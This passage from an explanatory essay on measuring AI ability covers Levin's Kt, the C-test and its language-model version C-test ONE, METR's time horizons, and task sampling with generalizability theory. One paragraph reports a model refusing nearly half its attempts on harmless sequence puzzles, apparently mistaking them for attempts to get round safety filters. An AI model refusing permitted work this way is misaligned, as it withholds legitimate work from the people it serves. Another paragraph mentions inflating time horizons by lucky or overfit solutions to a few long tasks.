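where U is a universal machine, one that can run any program written for any other machine once it has a translator. The choice of U matters only up to a point. As *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, the complexities of a text on two universal machines never differ by more than a constant, which is the same for every text. The constant is roughly the length of the translator.

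No program can calculate K for every text, and K ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version that counts both length and time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ steps(p) : U(p) = x }

A 20-bit program that prints a text in 1,024 steps gives a total of 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30 bits. If a 26-bit program prints the same text in 4 steps, its total is 26 + log₂(4) = 28 bits, so the text's Kt is at most 28.

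Kt measures difficulty because it limits how long a search can take. Levin's search runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A 20-bit program gets about one step in every 2²⁰, so its 1,024 steps are finished after about 2²⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2³⁰ steps in total, or about a billion. The exponent is the Kt of 30 bits from before, and each further bit doubles the search time. Someone with a good idea of where to look can be much faster.

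### The C-test of 1998

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, an intelligence test in which people continued series of letters. They generated the series with programs in a very simple computer language, and based the difficulty of each series on the shortest program for it that a systematic search could find.

Every item also had to have only one defensible answer. For example, the series "a, b, b, c, c" could not be in the test, because two rules that are about equally short continue it differently. The next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after the first appears twice.

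*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports that in preliminary experiments people succeeded less often as difficulty rose, and that their results correlated with their IQ scores. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that, as far as they knew, no formal definition of intelligence other than the C-test's had produced a usable test.

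However, a minimal computer language contains no knowledge of the world. A program that prints the months has to spell out all twelve names, so a series of months would count as very hard even though a schoolchild could continue it.

### A language model as the reference machine

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the simple language with a frozen language model. In its new test, C-test ONE, a prompt is the program and the model's step-by-step reasoning is that program's execution. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small open model set to always pick the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

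The cost of a prompt depends on how predictable its tokens are:

cost(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P(token | x and the earlier tokens)

Here x is the part of the sequence that the examinee sees. If the reference machine gives the three tokens of a prompt p probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/64, then cost(p | x) is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 bits. Counting every token equally would give about 17 bits per token, because the model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. An item's difficulty is the lowest value of cost(p | x) + log₂ τ among the prompts that work, where τ is the number of tokens the reference machine uses. If the machine can continue the sequence without a prompt, only the time term, log₂ τ, counts.

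One item begins "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5". The rule is to reverse the name of each month, keep the first three letters and add the month's number, so the next term is "enu6". Qwen3-14B failed without a hint and with the hint "nth month". It succeeded with the 39.5-bit hint "Month names reversed", using 1,792 tokens, so the difficulty is 39.5 + log₂(1,792) = 39.5 + 10.8 = 50.3 bits.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash generated 151 such rules and ran each one several times. It got the same sequence consistently for 107 of them. It also generated rival rules, which match the visible terms but continue differently. An item passed only if every rival was at least 20.6 bits longer than the shortest description of the intended sequence. The shortest exception clause takes 20.6 bits, so nobody can defend another answer by adding "except for the next term" to the intended rule. This left 71 items.

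In the last step, certification, Qwen3-14B receives the visible terms and a candidate description and has to produce up to 20 further terms. It succeeded on 51 items. A weak model can certify items that far stronger models fail because following a description is much easier than discovering the rule.

The checks for rival answers missed some in three of the 51 items. One item showed the words of "Mary had a little lamb", and the examinees reasonably continued the nursery rhyme. Hernández-Orallo found the three items afterwards and kept them in the results.

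### What the examinees could solve

Twelve language models took the test, from Qwen2.5-1.5B, tiny by current standards, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had three attempts at each item, and an attempt counted as a success only if all of the next five terms were right. The table gives their average success rate.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | All twelve examinees | Six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
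| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Across the 51 items, difficulty and average success had a rank correlation of −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. That is impressive for difficulties calculated without any examinee's answers. (Removing the three flawed items raises it to −0.84.)

It is less clear that this success is due to Levin's theory. The number of characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it gives a correlation of −0.68. The length of the best description, without the time term, gives −0.78, so running time, which distinguishes Kt from Kolmogorov complexity, adds almost nothing. This is partly because τ could not exceed 12,000 tokens, which limits the time term to about 13.6 bits. Kt has a clearer advantage over the number of characters on the harder half of the items, where its correlation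 with the success of the six strongest examinees is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the number of characters.

As in ADeLe, a model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. The fitted rate for GPT-5.6 Sol falls to two thirds at 129 bits and to one third at 190, so its ability is about 160 bits. The fit includes imaginary successes at zero difficulty, just as ADeLe adds imaginary failures at the high end. Leaving out the imaginary successes changes no model's ability by more than 6 bits.

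The curve predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will usually fail items above 190 bits, a range Hernández-Orallo calls a "supra-intelligence window". It contains ten items, the hardest at 380 bits. Five of the ten were never solved by any of the twelve examinees. One of these five, at 303 bits, pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers that come from squaring, adding digits, reversing them and sometimes halving the result. Most examinees continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong.

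The window exists but contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts. Because there are so few items, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so its actual rate in this range could be above one third. GPT-6 Astra, which scores higher on the Epoch index than any of the twelve models, was not tested.

### Another reference machine

A fixed scale shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. The theorem limits the disagreement between machines to a constant, but that constant can be large. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) recounts that Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable machines would disagree by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A few hundred bits hardly matter for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but the entire range of C-test ONE is 8 to 380 bits. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov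 complexity?* (2020) makes the same objection to experiments with complexities below about 20 bits, where the constant probably swamps the results.

The theorem may not apply to these machines. It requires that each machine can run everything the other can and, for Kt, that they can simulate each other in linear time, according to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007). A small language model with a limit on its reasoning makes mistakes and runs out of tokens. Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the main reference machine, certified only 32 items because it could not follow many of the descriptions that worked for Qwen3-14B.

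Hernández-Orallo therefore tested how much the choice matters by repeating the analysis with Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The difficulty of individual items changed a great deal. The item with the reversed months went from 50 bits to 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning. Some pairs of items also reversed their order of difficulty. Under Qwen3-14B, the difficulty is 12 bits for a running total of the units in the daily Islamic prayers and 66 for the US officer pay grades ("o-1, o-2, …"). Under Phi-4-reasoning, the figures are 103 and 8. The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.53 for the items that Qwen3-8B certified and −0.72 for those that Phi-4-reasoning certified.

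The examinees' abilities were much more stable. The twelve models ranked in nearly the same order under any two of the three reference machines, with rank correlations from 0.92 to 0.99. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and the zero point did not clearly shift. Hernández-Orallo compares this to kelvin and rankine, two temperature scales with the same zero and different units. If this holds up, changing the reference machine mostly changes the unit in which ability is measured.

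The evidence for a shared zero is still weak, in part because many of the abilities are extrapolations. With Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, the hardest item has a difficulty of 190 bits, but the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol crosses 50% at about 239 bits, and four other examinees also have abilities above 190. An ability of 160 bits means little unless the report also names the reference machine.

The reference machine's peculiarities also affect the difficulties. Hernández-Orallo had Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning take the 28 items that both had certified. The difficulties from Qwen3-14B predicted its own successes better than those from Phi-4-reasoning did (−0.51 against −0.33). Phi-4-reasoning's successes were also better predicted by its own difficulties, but by a smaller margin. The two sets predicted the successes of the twelve other examinees about equally well. A reference machine should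 therefore not be tested using difficulties computed from it, and its close relatives might have an advantage on such a test too.

A frozen open model stays available, but its knowledge stops at its training date. If a list of names becomes famous in 2030, the frozen model will need a prompt that spells it out, so the item will count as hard even though every new model knows the list. Hernández-Orallo expects to need a "staircase" of reference machines to cover a wider range of ability. Moving from one step to the next would require linking the machines' scales, which introduces error.

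In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues try to avoid human knowledge altogether. Like C-test ONE, their test is based on algorithmic complexity, but it uses mostly binary sequences. Hernández-Orallo objects that the test allows competing continuations of a sequence and treats shared culture as contamination. Binary sequences leave out most of what makes a language model useful, but C-test ONE has the drawback of depending on which texts the reference machine learned from.

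### Upper bounds

Every difficulty in the test is an upper bound, because a description that takes fewer bits could always exist. Checking all descriptions of up to 200 bits is impossible, so the pipeline runs only a few candidates per item. For the reversed months, it never ran "Months reversed", which takes 38.0 bits instead of 39.5 and would probably have worked.

Some errors are much larger. Two of the ten items above 190 bits have descriptions that contain whole lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest examinees solve both items on most attempts. A longer search had already lowered both values, and a better one could lower them further. Values on the scale can therefore change even if the reference machine stays the same. They also depend indirectly on current models, since a stronger model than Gemini 3.6 Flash would probably find shorter descriptions.

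The bound on search time is also extremely loose. GPT-5.6 Sol solves items of about 160 bits half the time while using at most 16,000 tokens, or about 2¹⁴. A blind search could take 2¹⁶⁰ steps. The model doesn't search blindly, so the theory doesn't show that each additional bit doubles its work. Hernández-Orallo presents the bit as a well-founded unit for the pace of AI progress. That holds for Levin's search, but for language models someone would have to measure how much more computation each additional bit requires.

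Kt can also make an item look too easy. A rule such as "the first byte of a standard hash of n" is short and quick to compute, so it would get a low Kt, but its terms look like random noise and give a solver no clue to the rule. The battery has no such items because Qwen3-14B can't compute a hash internally and so can't certify them. The same limit excludes every rule that takes more calculation than a small model can carry out, so the hardest items in the battery are hard mainly because their rules take many words to state.

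### Only sequences

All the items in C-test ONE ask for the continuation of a sequence, in English and mostly with material from Western culture. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that ordinary IQ tests measure narrow abilities, which people then use to predict how well someone would do on many other tasks. Those predictions may fail when the test-takers are not people. The same doubt applies to C-test ONE, because a model that is excellent at finding rules in sequences may not be good at repairing software.

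Extending the method to other tasks requires deciding what to measure. The rule that generates a sequence item is also its solution, but a game with hundreds of pages of rules might be easy to win by always making the same move. The 2014 note by Hernández-Orallo therefore bases difficulty on the simplest policy that does well enough, rather than on the complexity of the task. The author of a sequence item knows its rule from the start, but nobody has a short program that produces an acceptable legal brief or medical diagnosis, so those tasks offer no program length to measure.

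Legg and Hutter's measure of "universal intelligence" covers far more tasks but is much more sensitive to the reference machine. It averages an agent's results over all computable environments, weighting an environment of complexity K by 2⁻ᴷ. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits counts 128 times as much as one with 10 bits, and a different reference machine could swap their complexities. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* accepts that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. The C-tests avoid this by grouping items by difficulty, so that a few very simple tasks don't dominate the result.

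### Agreement with the Epoch index

If success on sequences reflects something broader, abilities in bits should agree with other measures. Ten of the twelve examinees have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For these ten, the rank correlation between ability in bits and the index score was 0.76, and the ordinary correlation was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.97.

This is useful evidence against the worry that the test measures only skill at puzzles. But the ten models range from small, cheap ones such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to some of the best available, and a high correlation is easy to get across such a wide range. The agreement is also not evidence about the unit, because stretching the scale doesn't change a rank correlation.

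For Claude Fable 5.1, the two measures describe slightly different systems. The model refused 100 of its 213 attempts, perhaps because the strange sequences resembled efforts to get around its safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which seems to have supplied about two fifths of the answers.

More fundamentally, the index cannot confirm that the new scale is independent of current models, because the index itself depends on them. The two may agree only because both reflect the mix of skills that developers now train for. The correlation also will not show which of them has failed if they stop agreeing for a new generation of models.

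The unsolved items allow a better check because their difficulties were recorded before any model solved them. If later models begin to solve items near 200 bits well before items near 300, the difficulty order will have held for models that were not used to set it. But Hernández-Orallo has published the whole battery, so later models may have trained on the answers, and a fair check would need new items from the same pipeline.

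## Does human working time provide a fixed unit?

C-test ONE needs a short description of each answer, which most work doesn't have. But researchers can time people on almost any task those people know how to do, without showing the task to a language model. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, expresses a model's ability as the length, in human working time, of the tasks it can complete.

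### Reading a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

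A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. The constant α reflects the model's overall level, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. At P = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is

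h = 2^(α/β)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on one such curve, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the first length and 4 to 1 at the second, which is 3.42 doublings shorter. So β is ln 4 / 3.42, or 0.405, and each doubling of length cuts the odds by a third. The curve implies a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 16-hour task. It also implies a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

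*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then P = 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is always 32% of h. For Claude Opus 4.5, this would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27. Its success rate falls much earlier, and then more slowly, than a constant failure rate would predict, so its 50% horizon alone is a poor guide to where it is reliable.

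### Whose minutes?

In METR's original method, a model's horizon does not depend on other models' results. Releasing a new model changes neither the task lengths nor the curves of older models. METR in effect predicts difficulty from a single feature of the task, as in Fischer's model, and estimates the weight of that feature from each model's own results.

The task lengths depend on a population of people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and pays them extra for speed or success. They start with little or no knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. If someone who knows the code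 would need only 30 minutes for such tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 30-minute horizon when measured by that person's working time.

If everyone had taken k times as long, α would change but β would not, since log₂(kt) = log₂ k + log₂ t. Every horizon would be k times as long, but the ratio between two models' horizons and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend therefore depends much less on the choice of people than any single horizon does.

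*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and supports this. It found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

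METR's averages also leave out failed attempts. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in 2 and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. Counting each failure as 8 hours raises it to 4.8, which is probably still too low, since the two who gave up hadn't finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures lengthens horizons by 28 to 47%.

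An error that grows with task length would also affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on harder tasks. Suppose it had, and tasks that METR measured at 8 hours would have taken typical testers 16 hours, while the one-hour tasks were measured correctly. A rise in the horizon from 1 to 8 hours on METR's scale would then be three doublings, but four for typical testers. If the rise took 21 months, the doubling time would be 7 months on METR's scale and a little over 5 months for typical testers.

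Human working speed can also change. Many programmers now work with AI assistants. If METR timed people who used them, the measured task times would fall, and so would the time horizon of a model that had not changed. METR could keep timing people without assistants, but then the unit would be based on a way of working that is becoming less common.

### Does time track difficulty?

For minutes to work as a scale of ability, tasks that take people longer must also be harder for models, and by a regular amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used a form of Rasch's model to estimate how difficult each task was for the models, then compared difficulty with human time. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

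Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, which better predicted success on held-out tasks. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

The better fit depends on the models again, because Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of their curve from the results of 26 models, and a new generation could change it. METR's straight line avoids this by assuming the shape in advance, but the assumption may be wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that AI systems can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, and can struggle with simple spatial reasoning that people do quickly. A training method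 that improved models' spatial reasoning would make those tasks easier for them without changing how long people take.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks, and the horizon is a fairly poor guide to whether GPT-5 can do a particular two-hour task.

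In some kinds of work, human time hardly predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found a low correlation for tasks about understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted little across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon should therefore be reported with the kind of task it refers to, just as an ability in bits should be reported with the reference machine.

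### Changing the tasks

METR (2026) expanded its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 long tasks to 31. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. The statistical interval for the old estimate, 129 to 211 days, only just includes the new one. Over two years, the change in doubling time raises the implied growth in the horizon from 21-fold to 48-fold.

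The choice of tasks affected the recent trend more than any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times did. Long tasks are scarce, so each one strongly affects the best models' horizons. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model could get a longer horizon by solving a few of the longest tasks through luck or overfitting.

The suite's tasks are also self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimated horizon more precise but would not correct this bias.

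### Past the longest tasks

METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated in a February 2026 progress report, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Horizons that long are extrapolations, like ADeLe abilities above level 5. If a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at 64 hours, but if it solved 80% of the eight-hour tasks, the curve would reach 50% at about 280 hours.

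Longer tasks would help, but timing two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take a working month would require about 16,000 hours, or eight years of one person's work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR already lacked usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. An estimate takes less time to obtain, but it is a judgment about the task, like a level on an ADeLe rubric, and nobody has checked it against the time a person takes to do the work.

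*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks with much longer estimated human times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The rapid growth seems well supported because it appears under many variations of the analysis, but the one-week figure is much less certain because it depends more on estimates.

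Some work has no natural length, even in principle. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. But a project that takes a team several months can usually be partly divided among its members, so its length depends on whether one counts calendar time, total hours worked or the time one person would need alone.

A task that no person can finish has no measured human time. Researchers could guess how long an expert would need to find a proof that no one has found yet, but they could not check the guess. If they leave such tasks out, human time cannot distinguish a model that can do everything people can do from one that can also do much more.

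Other tasks are easy to finish, and what matters is the quality of the work. For the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings still rely on people, but on their judgment rather than their working time. Two people might each spend a day designing an evaluation and produce work of very different value.

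### Agreement with the Epoch index

Human time could still be a good way to label an existing scale. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing the capability estimates behind the Epoch index with METR's horizons. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models that had both and checked it on the other 40%. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on their original scale. GPT-4, at 1.60, gets a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's estimate of about 4. GPT-5, at 2.65, gets 181 minutes, compared with METR's 137. The formula explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so combining benchmarks seems to have helped.

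An R² of 0.85 still allows large errors in hours. If horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2. Because the split was random, the formula was not tested on models released after the ones used to fit it. Both measures also rise with release date, which alone would make them correlate across several years of models. A more demanding test would compare models released within a few months of one another.

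The two measures are not fully independent either. They cover many of the same models, and the Epoch index includes coding benchmarks, and coding is also METR's main subject. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* now lists the horizons in the same collection as Epoch's other benchmarks. Anyone who repeats the comparison should check that the index excludes the horizons and any tasks the two measures share.

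Even with no overlap, the correlation could not show that the minutes are right. If every human time were twice as long, the constant in the formula would change, but R² would still be 0.85. Nguyen and Fithian found that rescaled abilities from their version of Rasch's model matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons may therefore be close to ordinary ability estimates labelled in minutes. Their agreement with the Epoch index is decent evidence that two different collections of tasks put models in a similar order, but it provides little evidence about the unit.

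Using the formula for other kinds of work is even riskier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch index with models' performance on work inside OpenAI and Google. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Models probably do worse on that work because it is messier than METR's tasks. The human times could also explain part of the gap if the companies' figures refer to employees who already know the project, who would need less time than METR's newcomers for the same task.

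## What can be learned by sampling tasks and running experiments instead?

A company that wants a language model to answer its customers' tax questions needs to know how often that model will answer them correctly. It doesn't need to know where the model falls on a scale of ability, or how long a person would take to answer. The model's success rate depends on one model and many tasks, so estimating it requires a sample of tasks but no other models.

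### A sample of tasks

Suppose the company draws 400 questions at random from those its customers sent last year, and the model answers 80% of them correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 76% to 84%. Halving the error takes 1,600 questions. Testing a hundred more models would not narrow the interval at all.

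This still involves a population, but one of tasks, which the company can list. Customers' questions change when tax law does, so the estimate will go out of date. The company can then draw a new sample, which is much easier than sampling from all the models anyone could train.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released official guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, that also makes this distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean.

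The two have different errors. Results vary between questions, because some are harder than others, and within a question, because a model may get it right on one run and wrong on the next. With one run per question, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), or 0.16 in the example. Suppose that 0.12 is between questions and 0.04 within them. With n questions and k runs of each, the standard errors are

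generalized accuracy: √((0.12 + 0.04/k)/n)

benchmark accuracy: √(0.04/(kn))

With 400 questions and one run, the standard error is 2.0 points for generalized accuracy (accuracy on all the questions customers might ask) and 1.0 point for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on these 400). With ten runs, the standard errors are 1.8 and 0.3 points. The extra runs leave very little uncertainty about how the model does on these 400 questions, but they barely reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on new ones. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out.

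NIST separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty. It applied this regression to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A set of those models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But success varied more between table questions than between logic questions, and repeated answers to the same table question were more consistent. Asking again is therefore more likely to help with a logic question than with a table question.

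The regression also gives narrower intervals than a plain average, but it requires more assumptions. If an evaluator fits it to several models at once, it estimates question difficulty from all their answers, so the estimate for one model may depend slightly on which others are included, which doesn't happen with a plain average.

For some uses, consistency matters as much as accuracy. NIST asked for comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, by the end of March 2026. A response from Princeton University argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective. The response draws on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and describes its findings as preliminary.

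### Related tasks and chosen mixtures

Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as ten questions about one document or ten bugs from one software project. A model that misreads the document may get all ten questions wrong. The formula for families of models applies here too, with tasks in place of models. If 400 tasks come in 40 groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the tasks were independent. The standard error rises from 2 points to 3.8, the same as with 108 independent tasks. Adding 400 more tasks would lower the standard error to 2.7 points if they came in 40 new groups of ten, but only to 3.7 if ten came from each existing group.

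A standard error does not account for a poor choice of domain. If a model solves 90% of coding tasks and 60% of legal ones, it scores 75% on an even mixture and 84% on one that is four fifths code. Both scores are correct, but for different populations of tasks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled sets of 1,000 questions, either at random, balanced by subject, or following the mixture of one of two existing evaluations. The choice of mixture systematically changed scores and rankings, and could reverse which of two models scored higher.

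Developers of most benchmarks collect questions that are available, easy to grade and hard for current models, rather than sampling at random from a defined set. Generalized accuracy then refers to accuracy on "similar" questions, with no list of which questions those are. The tax company's estimate is more trustworthy than most published scores mainly because the company drew its questions from the work it wants done.

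### Prompts, graders and runs

The company also had to choose a prompt and someone to grade the answers. Generalizability theory is a branch of psychometrics for estimating how well a score generalizes to other conditions the researcher would have accepted just as readily. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, describes the theory's two steps. A G-study estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, such as prompts or runs, and from their interactions. A D-study uses those estimates to calculate how precise the average score would be with more prompts or more runs.

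Suppose graders score each answer from 0 to 100, and a G-study of one model finds a variance of 900 between tasks, 9 between prompts and 4 between graders. Everything else, including differences between runs, has a variance of 700 and is independent for each grade. If every task meets every prompt and every grader, then

error variance = 900/tasks + 9/prompts + 4/graders + 700/(tasks × prompts × graders)

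| Tasks | Prompts | Graders | Grades needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 4.1 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1,600 | 3.7 points |
| 160 | 5 | 2 | 1,600 | 3.1 points |

With 1,600 grades, 160 tasks with several prompts and two graders give a better estimate than 1,600 tasks with one prompt and one grader. Prompts and graders contribute under 1% of the variance in a single grade, but they cause most of the error in the 1,600-task average, because adding tasks doesn't average out the effect of a single prompt or grader.

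Repeated runs can mislead for the same reason. As the tutorial explains, getting the same answers from a model every time supports a conclusion about that model with that prompt, not about other prompts.

Generalizability theory lets researchers treat a source of variation as random, meaning the conditions tested are a sample from a larger universe, or as fixed, meaning they are the only ones of interest. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the two types of writing task as fixed, because every version of the exam contains both, but treats the individual tasks and the raters as random. An evaluator who is interested in only one language model can treat that model as fixed and so doesn't need a population of models.

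Prompts raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody has a list of acceptable prompts either. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of commonly used strategies and argues that prompts account for little variance compared with other sources, but three families are very few for estimating a variance. A company can avoid the problem by testing the prompt it will use.

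### From performance to ability

The company learns that the model gets about 80% of such questions right under such conditions. This interpretation needs little evidence beyond good sampling and correct grading. Saying that the model has an ability to reason about tax law is a stronger claim, because it implies that something in the model produces the right answers and would also do so for questions unlike those in the sample. The model might instead have memorised the most common rulings.

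Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* compares results on reworded questions with results on new kinds of task. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, models stayed in almost the same order (a rank correlation above 0.9). But scores fell from 84.6% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% to 77.8% between two versions of a software repair benchmark. These drops show that a precise estimate for one domain can be useless for a neighbouring one. They don't prove that the models lacked the ability the older tests were meant to measure, since developers usually design a successor to be harder.

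A broader claim therefore needs a theory of what connects the tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions under which benchmark scores support different scientific claims, and examines them in image recognition, weather forecasting and the prediction of life events. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, models a construct as an unobserved variable that causes the scores. Researchers can test such a causal claim by experiment.

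### Predictions that could fail

If validity requires the attribute to cause the score, as Borsboom and colleagues hold, researchers can test for this in a single model. They can change something that should affect the attribute and check whether the score moves as predicted, then change something irrelevant and check whether the score stays the same. Sühr and colleagues list a model's parameters, training data and context as things to change. Researchers can also give a model a far longer test than a person would be willing to complete.

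They also insist that the prediction be risky. Machine learning researchers once judged "saliency maps", which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on, by whether they looked plausible. Networks with random weights turned out to produce similar maps. Personality scores have the same weakness. Human averages on a five-point questionnaire are close to the midpoint, and many items are reverse-worded, so a model that gives the same answer to every item can get a "human-like" profile.

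For a riskier test, suppose a theory holds that a model solves long calculations one step at a time and gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The model should then solve 77% of five-step problems, 60% of ten-step problems and 36% of twenty-step problems. If the experimenter supplies the correct result of the first ten steps of a twenty-step problem, the success rate should rise from 36% to 60%. Changing the names in a word problem should have no effect. Any of these predictions could fail, and testing them requires only one model and no assumptions about other models.

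Even if they all succeeded, the result would hold for that model but might not hold for others, which could reach the same scores in a different way. But it would be evidence about what happens within a single model, which correlations between models can't provide.

### Training on the test task

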